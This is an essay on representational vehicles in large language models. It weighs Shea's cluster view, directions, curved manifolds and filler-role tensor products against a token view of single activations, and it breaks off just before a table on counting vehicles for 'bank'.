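# Representational vehicles in large language models: how they are identified, what they cause, and whether they are types or tokens

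## What a representational vehicle is and where a language model might have one

A representational vehicle is a state or structure inside a system that carries a meaning, called its content. On a road map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the roads is the content. Anyone can measure the lines without knowing what they stand for. If a road closes, the lines stay on the paper and the map becomes wrong. Written words are also vehicles, and they need not have the properties they represent. For example, the word "red" can be printed in black ink.

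Philosophers of mind apply the distinction to thoughts and perceptions. A content may be an object, a property, a relation or a state of affairs, such as Paris being the capital of France. The vehicle is whatever in the brain carries that content, perhaps the firing rate of one neuron or a pattern across thousands. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, described vehicles as causally explanatory events, processes or states below the level of the whole person. She warned against projecting the properties of contents, including sameness, onto vehicles. A person may reason in much the same way about a triangle on the page and later about an imagined one, but the vehicles may differ.

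A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model assigns "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. The model may do this because it represents the subject as plural. The content of that representation would be that the subject is plural, and the vehicle would be whatever internal state carries that content. Identifying that state requires more than the model's output.

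Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any pattern of activity between input and output, but philosophers usually use the term more strictly. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, find that theories of content have converged on two conditions: the vehicle must reliably carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information in its later processing and behaviour. They add that a genuine representation can be incorrect. If the state that normally occurs with plural subjects occurs with a singular one, and the model then writes "are", the model has arguably misrepresented the subject. Describing this error requires distinguishing the vehicle, which occurred, from its content, which was false.

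### Two senses of "feature"

Researchers in interpretability, which studies how trained networks work internally, more often speak of "features". They use the word both for a vehicle and for what it represents. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, traced this double use through two influential papers. Olah and colleagues, in a 2020 paper on circuits in image classifiers, wrote that "Features are connected by weights", which makes a feature a part of the network. Elsewhere in the paper, they called dogs' heads and cats' whiskers features, and those belong to the picture or the animal. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve, but they also used it for curve detectors, which are inside a model. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language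 Models*, used the word in the internal sense, for directions that a model forms in its space of internal states.

The ambiguity conflates two research questions. The first is what a model represents, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things, or whether a language model represents facts about the world or only the statistics of words. The second is how the model represents it, such as in single neurons or across many, and in early layers or late ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends separating the questions because they may require different methods. A team could establish that a model distinguishes plural subjects from singular ones without knowing where it does so, or isolate a component with a clear effect on the output without being able to say what it represents.

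A commenter on Williams's post found this ambiguity less confusing than another one. In both uses, the commenter pointed out, a feature is one part of a whole that divides into parts. The commenter found it harder to distinguish features that researchers find by their local statistics from features they find by their effect on the whole computation. This second ambiguity is about how to find vehicles, and Williams's clearer vocabulary doesn't resolve it.

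### Types, tokens and text tokens

A word type is a general kind that can recur, and a word token is a particular mark in a particular place. The philosopher C. S. Peirce named this distinction in 1906. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* introduces it with a line from Gertrude Stein's poem *Sacred Emily*, "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose", which has three word types ("rose", "is" and "a") and ten word tokens.

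Tokens of one type need not look alike. According to the same encyclopedia entry, the noun "color" has two current spellings and eighteen earlier ones. Similarity in shape therefore cannot be all that makes two marks the same word. Deciding whether two internal states of a network are tokens of one type is harder, because no dictionary lists their variants.

The type-token distinction also applies to vehicles. A vehicle type is a kind of internal state that can occur many times, in one model or several. A vehicle token is one occurrence of that state at a particular time, in one run of one model. If someone gives a model "The keys to the cabinet" on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the same kind of internal state represents the subject as plural both times, there are two tokens of one vehicle type.

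"Token" already has another meaning in machine learning. A language model works on text tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An entry in that vocabulary is a type in Peirce's terms, since an entry such as "the" can occur anywhere in any text. A text token is also part of the model's input or output, whereas a vehicle token is an event inside the model. The two do not correspond one to one, because one text token produces activity at every layer and one vehicle might depend on several text tokens together.

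### Candidates inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which repeatedly revise a list of numbers for each text token. Suppose the prompt is "The keys to the cabinet" and each word is one text token. The model first looks up an embedding for each text token, a list of numbers that is the same wherever that text token appears. The five embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list at each of the five positions. Each new list is an activation vector, and the space of all possible activation vectors at a layer is that layer's activation space. A model with 32 layers computes 160 activation vectors for this prompt, then uses the final layer's vector at "cabinet" to assign a probability to every text token that could come next.

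Context changes the vectors as they pass through the model's layers. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) compares uses of the word "run" and finds that they fall into different groups in a model's internal space, one of which seems to contain uses that mean "flow". All the uses start from the same embedding, so the differences between them inside the model arise as it processes the text.

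Several things in this process could be vehicles.

**Weights** are the numbers that fix how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, separates contents stored in the weights from contents of the activation vectors that pass through the network. The weights seem a plausible vehicle for standing knowledge, such as which city is the capital of France, but a poor one for the plural number of this particular subject, because they do not change when "keys" becomes "key". Hurley distinguished what explains a particular thought on a particular occasion, which is the vehicle's role, from what explains why a thinker can have thoughts of that type at all, such as upbringing or evolution. The weights are hard to place in this distinction, because training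 belongs with upbringing, but the weights it produces also take part in every computation.

**Single neurons.** A neuron in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. Early work on image classifiers suggested that individual neurons might encode attributes such as red or a vertical edge. That match is in doubt for larger models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

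**Whole activation vectors.** The most inclusive candidate vehicle at a given position and layer is the entire list of numbers there. The vector at the word "keys" may carry the word's meaning, grammatical number and place in the sentence at once, so a theorist who wants a separate vehicle for each content has to divide the vector somehow.

**Directions.** A direction is a line of variation in activation space, along which a vector can have more or less of something. If *h* is an activation vector and *d* a direction of length one, the amount of *d* in *h* is the dot product

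*h* · *d* = *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*d*ₙ.

For example, if a layer has only two neurons, with *h* = (3, 1) and *d* = (0.6, 0.8), the amount of *d* in *h* is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A single neuron is the special case where *d* has a one in one place and zeros elsewhere; interpretability researchers call every other direction a "non-basis" direction. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, but a layer with thousands of neurons has many more *almost* perpendicular directions than neurons, so directions can represent more features than single neurons can. Many researchers now suspect that models encode features this way, "in superposition", as overlapping patterns across the same neurons.

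**Attention heads.** The plural information enters at "keys", but the model has to use it three positions later, at "cabinet". Attention heads move it there. Each layer has several heads, and each head gathers information from some positions and adds it to the vector at another. Millière and Buckner note that a head can specialise in one kind of relationship, such as subject-verb agreement. It is doubtful that this makes the head a vehicle, since it could instead be the mechanism that moves a vehicle between positions.

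**Relations between vectors.** An attention head computes a "query" vector at "cabinet" and a "key" vector at "keys", then takes their dot product as a score. A high score means that much information will flow from "keys" to "cabinet". Mallory proposes that the relations these scores capture carry content in addition to the content of directions. On his account, a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation in the network exploits it. Attention heads perform such an operation. Older recurrent networks, which compress earlier input into a single running state, have no operation that compares one embedding with another. Hurley had already allowed for vehicles of this sort in the brain, where relations among events in a distributed process might carry content without any single cell monitoring them.

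Researchers have three main tools for investigating these candidates. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from activation vectors. For example, researchers can train one on vectors from sentences whose subjects are labelled singular or plural, then test it on new sentences. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained without labels to reconstruct each activation vector from a few directions in a large learned set. How finely it divides the activity depends on the experimenter's settings, and Williams and colleagues observe that the field lacks a principled way to choose among the results. In an intervention, researchers change an internal state while the model runs and observe the downstream effects. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations damaged its subject–verb agreement,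 which is evidence that the model had been using that information.

### Three questions that divide the views

Some theorists identify vehicles with types, usually clusters or directions in activation space. Others identify them with single occurrences. A third group, including Mallory, accepts several kinds of vehicle in one model. Their disagreements concern three questions.

*Must a vehicle be identifiable independently of its meaning?* Non-semantic individuation means saying which vehicle is which, and when two are the same, without mentioning what they represent. This is easy for ink on a map but harder for a network, because researchers build a probe for plural subjects by starting with the label "plural" and fitting a direction to it, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces directions that they label afterwards. If "the vehicle for plural" means only "whatever carries the plural", citing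 it explains very little about why the model wrote "are". The issue is pressing for anyone who is more confident about vehicles than about contents. The philosopher Frances Egan, whose 2025 book Mace and Roskies discuss in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, is a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about contents, so she needs vehicles whose identity does not depend on the contents that theorists assign them.

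Williams and colleagues hold that vehicles must act on one another and ultimately generate the system's behaviour. A successful probe cannot show that they do, since the system may not use the information the probe reads. The requirement also raises a puzzle if vehicles are types, because Peirce held, as Liebesman recounts in the encyclopedia entry *Types and Tokens*, that only tokens have causal properties. On that view, a direction understood as a repeatable type has no effects itself, and the effects come from particular activations on particular runs. Philosophers who locate types in their instances do not face the puzzle in this form.

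Re-identification means establishing that two occurrences are of the same vehicle. Within one model, "The keys to the cabinet" and "The dogs near the fence" produce different activation vectors at every layer, so a claim that both contain the same plural vehicle needs a standard for which differences to ignore. Re-identification is harder between models, because two networks may have different numbers of neurons, and nothing guarantees that the fortieth neuron in one corresponds to the fortieth in the other. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) examines this case in four models of differing design, and uses the distinction between vehicle and content to limit what a successful transfer could prove. A state moved into a second network might have the right effects there without settling what it represents.

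## The view that vehicles are types: clusters and directions

Theorists who identify vehicles with types have to say which differences between activation vectors make them different vehicles. The philosopher Nicholas Shea answered this for connectionist networks, the small neural networks that researchers began to study widely in the 1980s. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) proposed that the vehicles are clusters of activation vectors. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) returned to how vehicles should be individuated and used his answer to argue that such networks contain representations at all.

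His basic case is a network simpler than a transformer. An input layer receives a coded example, one or more hidden layers transform it, and an output layer gives the answer by activating the neuron for one category.

### Four requirements on a description of vehicles

Shea started from a sceptical position he called "brute associationism". On this view, a network has enough spare capacity to fit its training examples, and there is nothing more to say about how it succeeds.

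In one sense the mechanism is no mystery. A network's layout, its weights and the function that each neuron applies fix its response to every possible input. But this description fits only one network. Two networks with the same layout, trained on the same examples, usually end up with quite different weights, because they start from different random weights and may receive the examples in a different order. If both classify the examples correctly, their weights don't reveal what they have in common. Shea therefore set four requirements on a non-semantic description of a network's states:

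1. It leaves out the details of particular activation patterns and particular weights.
2. It captures an underlying property of the network that could be the mechanism by which it performs its task.
3. It can apply to other networks trained on the same problem.
4. It helps to explain how the network also gives correct answers for inputs outside its training set.

He called such a description a "syntax", but he did not assume that the vehicles combine as words do in a sentence.

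Shea was looking for a description that captures the mechanism and applies to more than one network, but it is hard to do both. A complete list of the weights describes the mechanism of only one network. A table of inputs and correct answers applies to every successful network but leaves out the mechanism.

### The objection to single neurons

In a classifier's output layer, each neuron represents one category because the designers assigned it that category. Many theorists interpreted the hidden layers the same way. They took each hidden neuron to represent whatever the inputs that activated it most strongly had in common, and a pattern of activation across the layer to represent a blend of those properties.

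Shea thought the single-neuron reading was a mistake, for several reasons. The inputs that activate a hidden neuron are often so varied that only a long list of alternatives covers them. Content also becomes unstable, since adding one neuron to the layer changes the content of every pattern across it, even if the network's answers stay the same. The reading rarely gives the same contents to two networks that perform the same task, so it cannot explain their shared success. It also offers no clear account of how either network handles new inputs. Finally, a network with random weights already has neurons that respond to some inputs more than others, so the single-neuron reading would give contents to a network that has not learned anything.

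Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* adds an example from an input layer. Laakso and Cottrell built networks that classified colours, and one of their coding schemes described each colour patch by its reflectance at 12 wavelengths. Each reading was a number from 0 to 255 written as eight binary digits, so the network needed 12 × 8 = 96 input neurons. A reading of 211, for instance, becomes 11010011. It is hard to say what one of these digits represents on its own, because it has meaning only as part of its group of eight.

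None of this rules out a single neuron being a vehicle. Shea accepted that clusters sometimes correspond to individual neurons, and he treated an output neuron as a special case of a cluster. He objected to assuming in advance that single neurons are the basic vehicles.

### Clusters and the example of NETtalk

Shea's procedure for finding clusters begins after training, with the weights fixed. A researcher runs all the training examples through the network again and records the hidden layer's activation vector for each. The researcher discards the few examples the network still gets wrong, measures the distance between every pair of remaining vectors, and groups those that are close to one another and far from the rest. Only relative distance matters, so the procedure needs no universal standard of how close two vectors must be.

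NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg described in 1987, converted English text into phonemes, the units of sound that make up spoken words. Each output neuron stood for one phoneme. The researchers matched each example with its nearest neighbour in the hidden layer, then matched the pairs with their nearest pairs, and continued until they had a tree of similarities. The broadest division in the tree was between vowels and consonants. The network developed this division while learning to identify individual phonemes. The hidden layer did not have it before training, and no output neuron marked it.

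Shea argued that closeness between activation vectors has a causal role, in answer to a possible objection that clusters are merely the structure people find easiest to see. The next layer multiplies the hidden activations by fixed weights, so two nearby vectors give it similar inputs, whatever those weights are. Two distant vectors can produce similar results only if the weights happen to bring them together.

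This answer is slightly too strong, because large weights can turn a small difference in one layer into a large difference in the next. Shea allowed for this with an optional refinement, in which the researcher also checks how much a small change at each point alters the next layer's response. Two neighbouring vectors on opposite sides of a sharp change would then go into separate clusters. The refinement ties the types more closely to how the network works, but the researcher now has to choose how sharp a change must be to separate clusters, as well as how to group the points.

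### The argument from new inputs

Shea's main argument for treating clusters as vehicles concerns inputs outside the training set. Suppose NETtalk has to pronounce the "a" in a new word. The exact activation vector in its hidden layer is new, so at that level of detail nothing links this case to earlier ones. In many networks, however, the vectors for new inputs fall inside clusters that formed during training. If this one falls inside the vowel cluster, the network goes through the same sequence as it did for many training words, from input to vowel cluster to phoneme.

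That explains why the network processes the new word in a familiar way, but not why processing it that way gives a correct answer. Shea thought that luck was very unlikely, and that the coded inputs could not explain it because the new codes differ from all the old ones. He concluded that the new example must share some task-relevant property with the old examples in the cluster, which in this case is that the sounds are all vowels.

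The cluster therefore represents that the current example is a vowel. More generally, Shea held that a cluster represents the property that its examples share, that distinguishes them from the examples in other clusters, and that bears on the correct output. On this account, the network can misrepresent an example, as it does when a consonant produces a vector in the vowel cluster.

Failures fit the same pattern. Shea retells the philosopher Andy Clark's story of a network that researchers trained to tell photographs with camouflaged tanks from photographs without them. It did well on the original photographs but failed badly on a new batch. In the original set, all the photographs with tanks had been taken in the morning and those without tanks in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the light. The researchers never published the work, so the story is better treated as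 an illustration than as evidence.

The step about coded inputs is the weakest. Two codes can differ and still resemble each other, so NETtalk might pronounce a new word correctly because its spelling resembles that of a word in its training data. Shea could reply that similar spellings help only because they tend to go with similar sounds, which brings the property back into the explanation. This reply is plausible for vowels, but it requires a reasonably simple property behind the resemblance. A network might instead rely on many small regularities with nothing in common. Shea accepted that how many networks meet his conditions is an empirical question.

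Of the cases in his thesis, the closest to a modern language model is a network that Jeffrey Elman described in 1990. Elman trained it to predict the next word in a body of text, with each word coded as an arbitrary string of digits. The hidden layer separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and words for humans from words for animals. Similarity between the codes could not explain these groupings, because the codes contained no information about grammar.

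### How much variation one type can include

Shea offered two versions of the proposal, which differ on when two states are of the same type. In the modest version, the basic vehicles are the activation vectors at the centres of the clusters. The network's other activation vectors are combinations of these, and each combination is a distinct vehicle. In the radical version, all the vectors inside a cluster are instances of one type, and a description of the network can omit the differences between them.

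Shea compared the radical version to a digital computer in which any voltage between 0 and 1.4 volts counts as a 0 and any higher voltage counts as a 1. Wires at 0.3 and 1.1 volts are in different physical states, but both carry a 0, and we can explain what the program does without mentioning the exact voltages. In the same way, two words could produce different vectors in NETtalk's hidden layer that are tokens of the same vehicle type.

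Engineers build the voltage threshold into a computer, whereas a network's clusters form during training and may have vague edges. The difference between 0.3 and 1.1 volts also has no effect on a computer's later steps, but a network's later layers may use a vector's exact position within its cluster. NETtalk's must do so to some extent, since it has to produce a particular vowel. Shea acknowledged this and proposed several levels of description, with broad types at one level and finer types below them. The number of vehicle types then depends on the level specified.

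*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes the activation spaces of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, in a way that resembles Shea's proposal. Its statistical method divides the space into many overlapping regions. It describes each region by its centre and the main ways vectors vary around that centre, so it records both a vector's region and its position within that region. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues tested whether the method could locate concepts and steer a model, which means changing its output by changing its internal states. The method did better than others that use no labels, and it often steered more effectively than sparse autoencoders.

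These results suggest that regions are a useful unit in large models, but they do not show that the boundaries between regions exist in the model itself. This kind of method will divide any cloud of points into as many regions as the researchers request, even if the cloud has no gaps.

In a language model, one activation vector may also carry several contents at once, a problem that barely arises for NETtalk. If a researcher clusters whole vectors, the vector for "keys" may end up near the one for "key" and far from the one for "dogs", even though "keys" and "dogs" are both plural. If "keys" and "dogs" are to share a vehicle for plurality, that vehicle must be a type that takes up only part of the vector.

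### Directions as types

Directions can provide this. Shea had already taken a step towards them when he considered layers in which some clusters are sums of others. He suggested finding the basic clusters with principal components analysis, which identifies the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of points. He warned that many sets of directions can account for the same points equally well, and he wanted to choose a set in which most directions correspond to regions that clusters occupy.

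Current work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents concepts as directions. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, state it as a sum. If an activation vector *h* encodes *n* concepts, and *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the vectors for those concepts, then

*h* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. If the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then the vector for "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5).

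To find how much of the "dogs" direction this contains, divide the "dogs" vector by its length, which is about 2.02. This gives a direction of length one, about (0.99, −0.15). The dot product is

2.6 × 0.99 + 1.5 × (−0.15) ≈ 2.35.

About 2.02 of this comes from the "dogs" vector. The remaining 0.33 comes from "jump", because the two vectors are not quite perpendicular.

If the hypothesis is true, the direction (0.99, −0.15) repeats in every sentence about dogs. The amount varies from one occurrence to the next. For a concept such as sentiment, a larger amount might mean that a review is more positive, but it is less clear what a larger amount would mean for "dogs".

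The example also shows that a direction alone does not determine when a vehicle occurs. The vector for "jump" contains 0.33 of the "dogs" direction even though "jump" has nothing to do with dogs. Almost every activation vector contains some amount of almost every direction, so if any amount were enough, the vehicle for "dogs" would occur nearly all the time. A direction therefore needs a threshold, as a wire does. A sparse autoencoder provides one by setting most amounts to zero, but that threshold is part of the autoencoder, and the model's later layers may respond to smaller amounts.

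In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch defined a concept's direction using counterfactual pairs, which differ only in that concept, and connected this definition to probes and interventions. They found such directions in the language model LLaMA-2, which supports the claim that some concepts have directions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) distinguishes this weak version of the linear representation hypothesis from a strong version, on which all or nearly all concepts have directions, and judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformers.

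In his own experiments, Braun used 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality to compare Llama 2-7B-Chat's activations on answers that displayed a behaviour with its activations on answers that did not. He then built a steering vector for each behaviour from the differences between the paired activations. Adding this vector changed the model's behaviour fairly reliably when the differences pointed in similar directions, and less reliably when they were more scattered. Only the behaviours with consistent differences are good candidates for a single repeatable direction.

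Even for the good candidates, similar effects on behaviour do not show whether there is one vehicle type or several. Braun built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt and found that the vectors for a given behaviour pointed in distinct directions, yet worked about equally well overall. All seven may overlap with one underlying direction and differ only in irrelevant ways, or the behaviour may depend on several states, with each kind of prompt picking up a different mixture of them.

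There is also evidence that one direction can hold more than one vehicle type. Braun cites experiments by Csordás and colleagues on recurrent networks, in which different distances along the same direction stood for different classes, rather than for different strengths of the same thing. A theorist would therefore have to identify each vehicle type with both a direction and a range of distances along it.

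### Curved manifolds

A manifold here is a smooth line or surface in activation space, which may be curved. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati and colleagues studied such curves in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. They gave it long lists of whole numbers drawn at random around some average. The model can estimate the average and spread from such a list, and its predictions for the next number reflected both. When the researchers kept the spread fixed and raised the average, the activation vectors moved along a curved line.

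They then compared two ways of steering the model from one average to another. Moving the activation vector in a straight line changed the predicted average but also increased the predicted spread. Moving it along the curve changed the average and, over a certain range, left the spread almost unchanged. The straight line took the vector through parts of the space that the model does not normally use.

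A theorist who counts directions would find many vehicle types along the curve rather than one, because the direction of variation changes along it. Probes give some support to this count, since a probe trained to recognise one average works only for nearby averages. A theorist who counts clusters would also find several types, by covering the curve with regions placed end to end.

It seems better to count the curve as one type that varies by degree. The curve has no gaps, so a researcher would have to choose where the "average of about 400" region ends and the "average of about 500" region begins. Moving along it also changes one feature of the model's predictions in a regular way. That kind of regular change is also why a straight direction looked like a single type, so on this view a type need not be straight. Finer types may still be useful for some purposes, as Shea's levels of description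 allow, but the curve explains why they come in a particular order.

The spread is harder to accommodate. If the average had one curve and the spread had another, we would expect under the linear hypothesis that a model represents both by adding a position on one curve to a position on the other. When Sarfati and colleagues tested this, the sums matched the real activation vectors near the point where the two curves met but became less accurate further away. The model therefore does not have two separate vehicles that simply add together. It may have a single surface on which every point stands for both an average and a spread. One vehicle type would then carry two contents that people find natural to separate.

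### The same word in different roles

If the vector for "cats chase dogs" is the sum of three word vectors, then "dogs chase cats" has the same vector, because the order of addition does not change a sum. The vector therefore does not show who is chasing whom. Grammatical number raises the same difficulty. "The keys to the cabinet" contains a plural noun and a singular one, and if a model only added "plural" and "singular", the sum would not show which one the verb should agree with.

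One solution is to give every combination its own direction, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". Zhang and McCoy doubt that language models do this, because the number of combinations becomes enormous. Their test sentences had the form "the linguist will see the chef", and any of 77 occupations could appear in either position. The nouns alone would need 154 directions, and the total grows with every new position.

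They propose instead that models combine *fillers*, such as "cats", with *roles*, such as "subject". Each filler has a vector *f*, each role has a vector *r*, and the model binds them with a tensor product, written ⊗, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The whole sentence is the sum of the bound pairs:

*h* = *f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + … + *f*ₙ ⊗ *r*ₙ.

Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). The following calculation leaves out the verb.

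| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum of the nouns | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Subject bound to its role | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 3, 0, 0) |
| Object bound to its role | (0, 0, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 2, 1) |
| Sum of the bound pairs | (2, 1, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 2, 1) |

The two sentences now have different vectors. But "cats" as subject is (2, 1, 0, 0) and "cats" as object is (0, 0, 2, 1), and these are perpendicular because their dot product is zero. A theorist who identifies vehicle types with directions must therefore say that the two occurrences of "cats" have no vehicle in common. That seems wrong, because the pair (2, 1) appears in both. An operation called unbinding recovers the pair, in this example by reading the first two numbers for the subject and the last two for the object. In a real network the numbers are mixed together and the repeated pair is not visible, but a similar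 calculation can often recover the filler.

McCoy and colleagues looked for this structure in seven language models. They trained a separate system, built around the filler-role formula, to imitate a model's activation vectors. When they replaced the original vectors with the imitations, the model's behaviour stayed largely the same. They could also edit the structure for a sentence such as "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object, the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

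Another of their tests gives more direct evidence about how many types there are. They fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the formula still worked for sentences in which it was. If "scientist as subject" had its own unrelated direction, fitting the formula to the other sentences would not have helped to predict it. The result therefore favours a single vehicle type for "scientist" that recurs in different roles. The same reasoning applies to the roles, since the subject role recurs with different nouns. Occurrences of the "scientist" type lie along different directions in the model's activation space, so the type is not itself a direction. The rule that combines fillers with roles unites these occurrences.

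On this view, the directions that researchers find with probes are real regularities, but they result from a structure with fewer and more widely shared parts. Zhang and McCoy show that a probe for a sentence's subject can work by unbinding the subject role, and that replacing one subject with another should add the same shift to the vector, whatever the rest of the sentence is. In one model, ModernBERT, these shifts were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 (1 would mean exactly the same direction).

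The formula fits some networks better than others. In small recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of digits, Zhang and McCoy could replace the real vectors with imitations and get the right output 99.97% of the time. In models designed to produce a single vector for a whole sentence, the formula accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the vectors. In general language models, they examined the vector at the full stop and could guarantee only that the formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation. The remaining variation may have nothing to do with who did what to whom, or it may reflect structure that the formula leaves out. They also specified the fillers and roles themselves and used sentences with one fixed pattern, so it is uncertain whether the same types would appear in ordinary text, where the roles are less obvious.

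## The view that vehicles are tokens: single occurrences in a single run

On the token view, a vehicle is one activation vector, or part of one, that the model computes at one layer and one text position during one run. It exists only during that run, and if the same numbers appear in a later run, they make up a second vehicle exactly like the first. A type such as "vowel" or "scientist" leaves out most of what happens when a network runs, including, on this view, the vehicle itself.

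None of the philosophers discussed so far defends this view as a complete theory, and its best arguments are reconstructed from remarks they make in defence of other views. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* describes representations as "concrete particulars", which are individual things that exist at a place and time, unlike kinds. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, also treats vehicles as concrete particulars, and includes both lasting things, such as neurons, and passing events, such as their firing. Even Shea wrote that each token representation in a connectionist network consists of the activation levels of all the neurons in a layer. All of them then sort these particulars into types, which a strict token theorist would not do.

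### The argument from causation

A vehicle has to help cause what the system does next. Causes happen at particular times, and so do the instances of a type, but the type itself doesn't. If only particular occurrences cause anything, then only they can be vehicles.

The argument fits how a network computes. If a neuron's activation is 0.83, the next layer multiplies 0.83 by a weight. The result would be the same whether or not the whole vector belonged to a cluster or similar vectors had occurred before. Shea raised this objection to his own proposal. If a particular activation pattern causes the pattern in the next layer, the cluster seems to have no further causal role.

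His answer was that the same difficulty arises whenever a physical system has two levels of description. We can describe a computer by its voltages or by its program, and few people conclude that the program is irrelevant to what the computer does. In the higher-level description of a network, an input causes the network to "token" a cluster (produce an instance of it), which causes the network to token an output. This answer shows that the difficulty is no greater for clusters than for programs. It also partly supports the token view, because a tokening is an event that happens at a particular time.

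The type theorist can accept that every cause is an occurrence and still ask why it has the effects it does. A key opens a lock because of its shape, and another key of the same shape would open it too. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, describes the common view that representations are physical particulars, which the token argument relies on, and that they interact in virtue of non-semantic properties such as their form, which the type theorist's reply relies on. An activation vector has its effects because of the numbers in it, and any vector with the same numbers would have the same effects at the same point in the same computation. Citing only the particular event therefore doesn't explain why an identical event had the same result yesterday.

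*The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* argues that the reason to have a concept of vehicles is to make this kind of generalisation. It distinguishes a vehicle from its realizers, the physical structures that play the vehicle's role. Two neural structures realize the same vehicle if they share the properties that the system's mechanisms are sensitive to. In these terms, the things the token theorist calls vehicles are realizers.

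The paper uses the distinction against the philosopher Robert Rupert, who claimed that the *number* of active vehicles can explain behaviour. In one of his examples, an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a colour-cancelling image to the other. People report only a field of colour, and a brain area that responds to faces is less active than when they consciously see a face. Rupert suggested that fewer face representations are active. The paper replies that a number can explain something only if the things counted share a relevant property. If ten states matter because each is a face representation, their differences are irrelevant to the explanation, and they are ten realizers of one vehicle.

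Numbers of occurrences can certainly matter in a language model. An attention head turns its scores into shares that add up to one, by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose that the head is gathering information for the word "bank", which has a score of 0 with itself and a score of 1 with "river", and ignore all other words. With one "river" in the prompt, the share of the information that comes from it is

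*e*¹ / (*e*¹ + *e*⁰) ≈ 0.73.

With two occurrences of "river" that have the same score, their combined share is

2*e*¹ / (2*e*¹ + *e*⁰) ≈ 0.84.

The second occurrence changes the result, although it adds no new type. A theory of vehicles therefore needs a way to count occurrences. But the two contributions add up as they do because the occurrences are alike, so the example also supports the type theorist's claim about why occurrences have the effects they do. The causal argument shows that each effect in a network has a particular cause, but not that we could explain those effects without types.

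### The argument from truth

The other argument for the token view is about content. On Shea's account, activity in NETtalk's vowel cluster represents that the currently presented sound is a vowel. The representation has no separate parts for "this sound" and "is a vowel". Shea compares it to placing a feature on whatever is in front of the system, and insists its content is a complete claim that can be true or false.

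The vowel cluster is a region of activation space that exists whether the network is processing an "a", a "t" or nothing. Only activity in the cluster on a particular occasion can be true or false. If a vehicle is whatever carries a content that can be true or false, the vehicle seems to be the single occurrence of that activity.

Sentences are similar. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026) discusses "The leaves are green", said of a plant whose brown leaves someone has painted green. The sentence is true on some occasions, perhaps when a photographer needs a green background, and false on others, perhaps when a botanist asks about the species. The words are the same each time, so truth belongs to a particular use of them.

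This argument works for contents about the case at hand, such as whether a prompt's subject is plural, and these include most of what a model would need to represent about a particular prompt. It doesn't work for a content like "Paris was the capital of France in 1990". That sentence has the same truth value whenever anyone writes it, so there is little harm in calling the sentence type true. If a model had a state with that content, we could call the state type true as well.

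The type theorist can give the same reply even for these contents. One occurrence represents that a sound is a vowel and another that a sound is a consonant because the two occurrences belong to different clusters. Each occurrence has its own truth value, but its type determines which property it attributes to the sound.

### Counting the vehicles for "bank"

Suppose someone gives a model the prompt "They fished from the river bank then borrowed money from the bank", and each word is one text token. The prompt has 12 text tokens but uses only 9 vocabulary entries, because "from", "the" and "bank" each occur twice. A model with 32 layers computes 12 × 32 = 384 activation vectors, 64 of them at the two positions where "bank" occurs.

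Both occurrences of "bank" start with the same embedding, except that some models add position information at this stage. Their vectors diverge as attention heads bring in information from "river" at one position and from "borrowed money" at the other.

The vectors for the two senses of "bank" probably diverge enough to fall into separate clusters. Grindrod cites experiments by Nair and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which they averaged the vectors for each sense of a word and measured the distances between the averages. Senses that people judged to be unrelated, such as the two senses of "bank", tended to be further apart than related ones.

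The table gives the counts at the two "bank" positions, first for the embeddings and then for one later layer. Each vector is assumed to carry one relevant content, the sense of the word.

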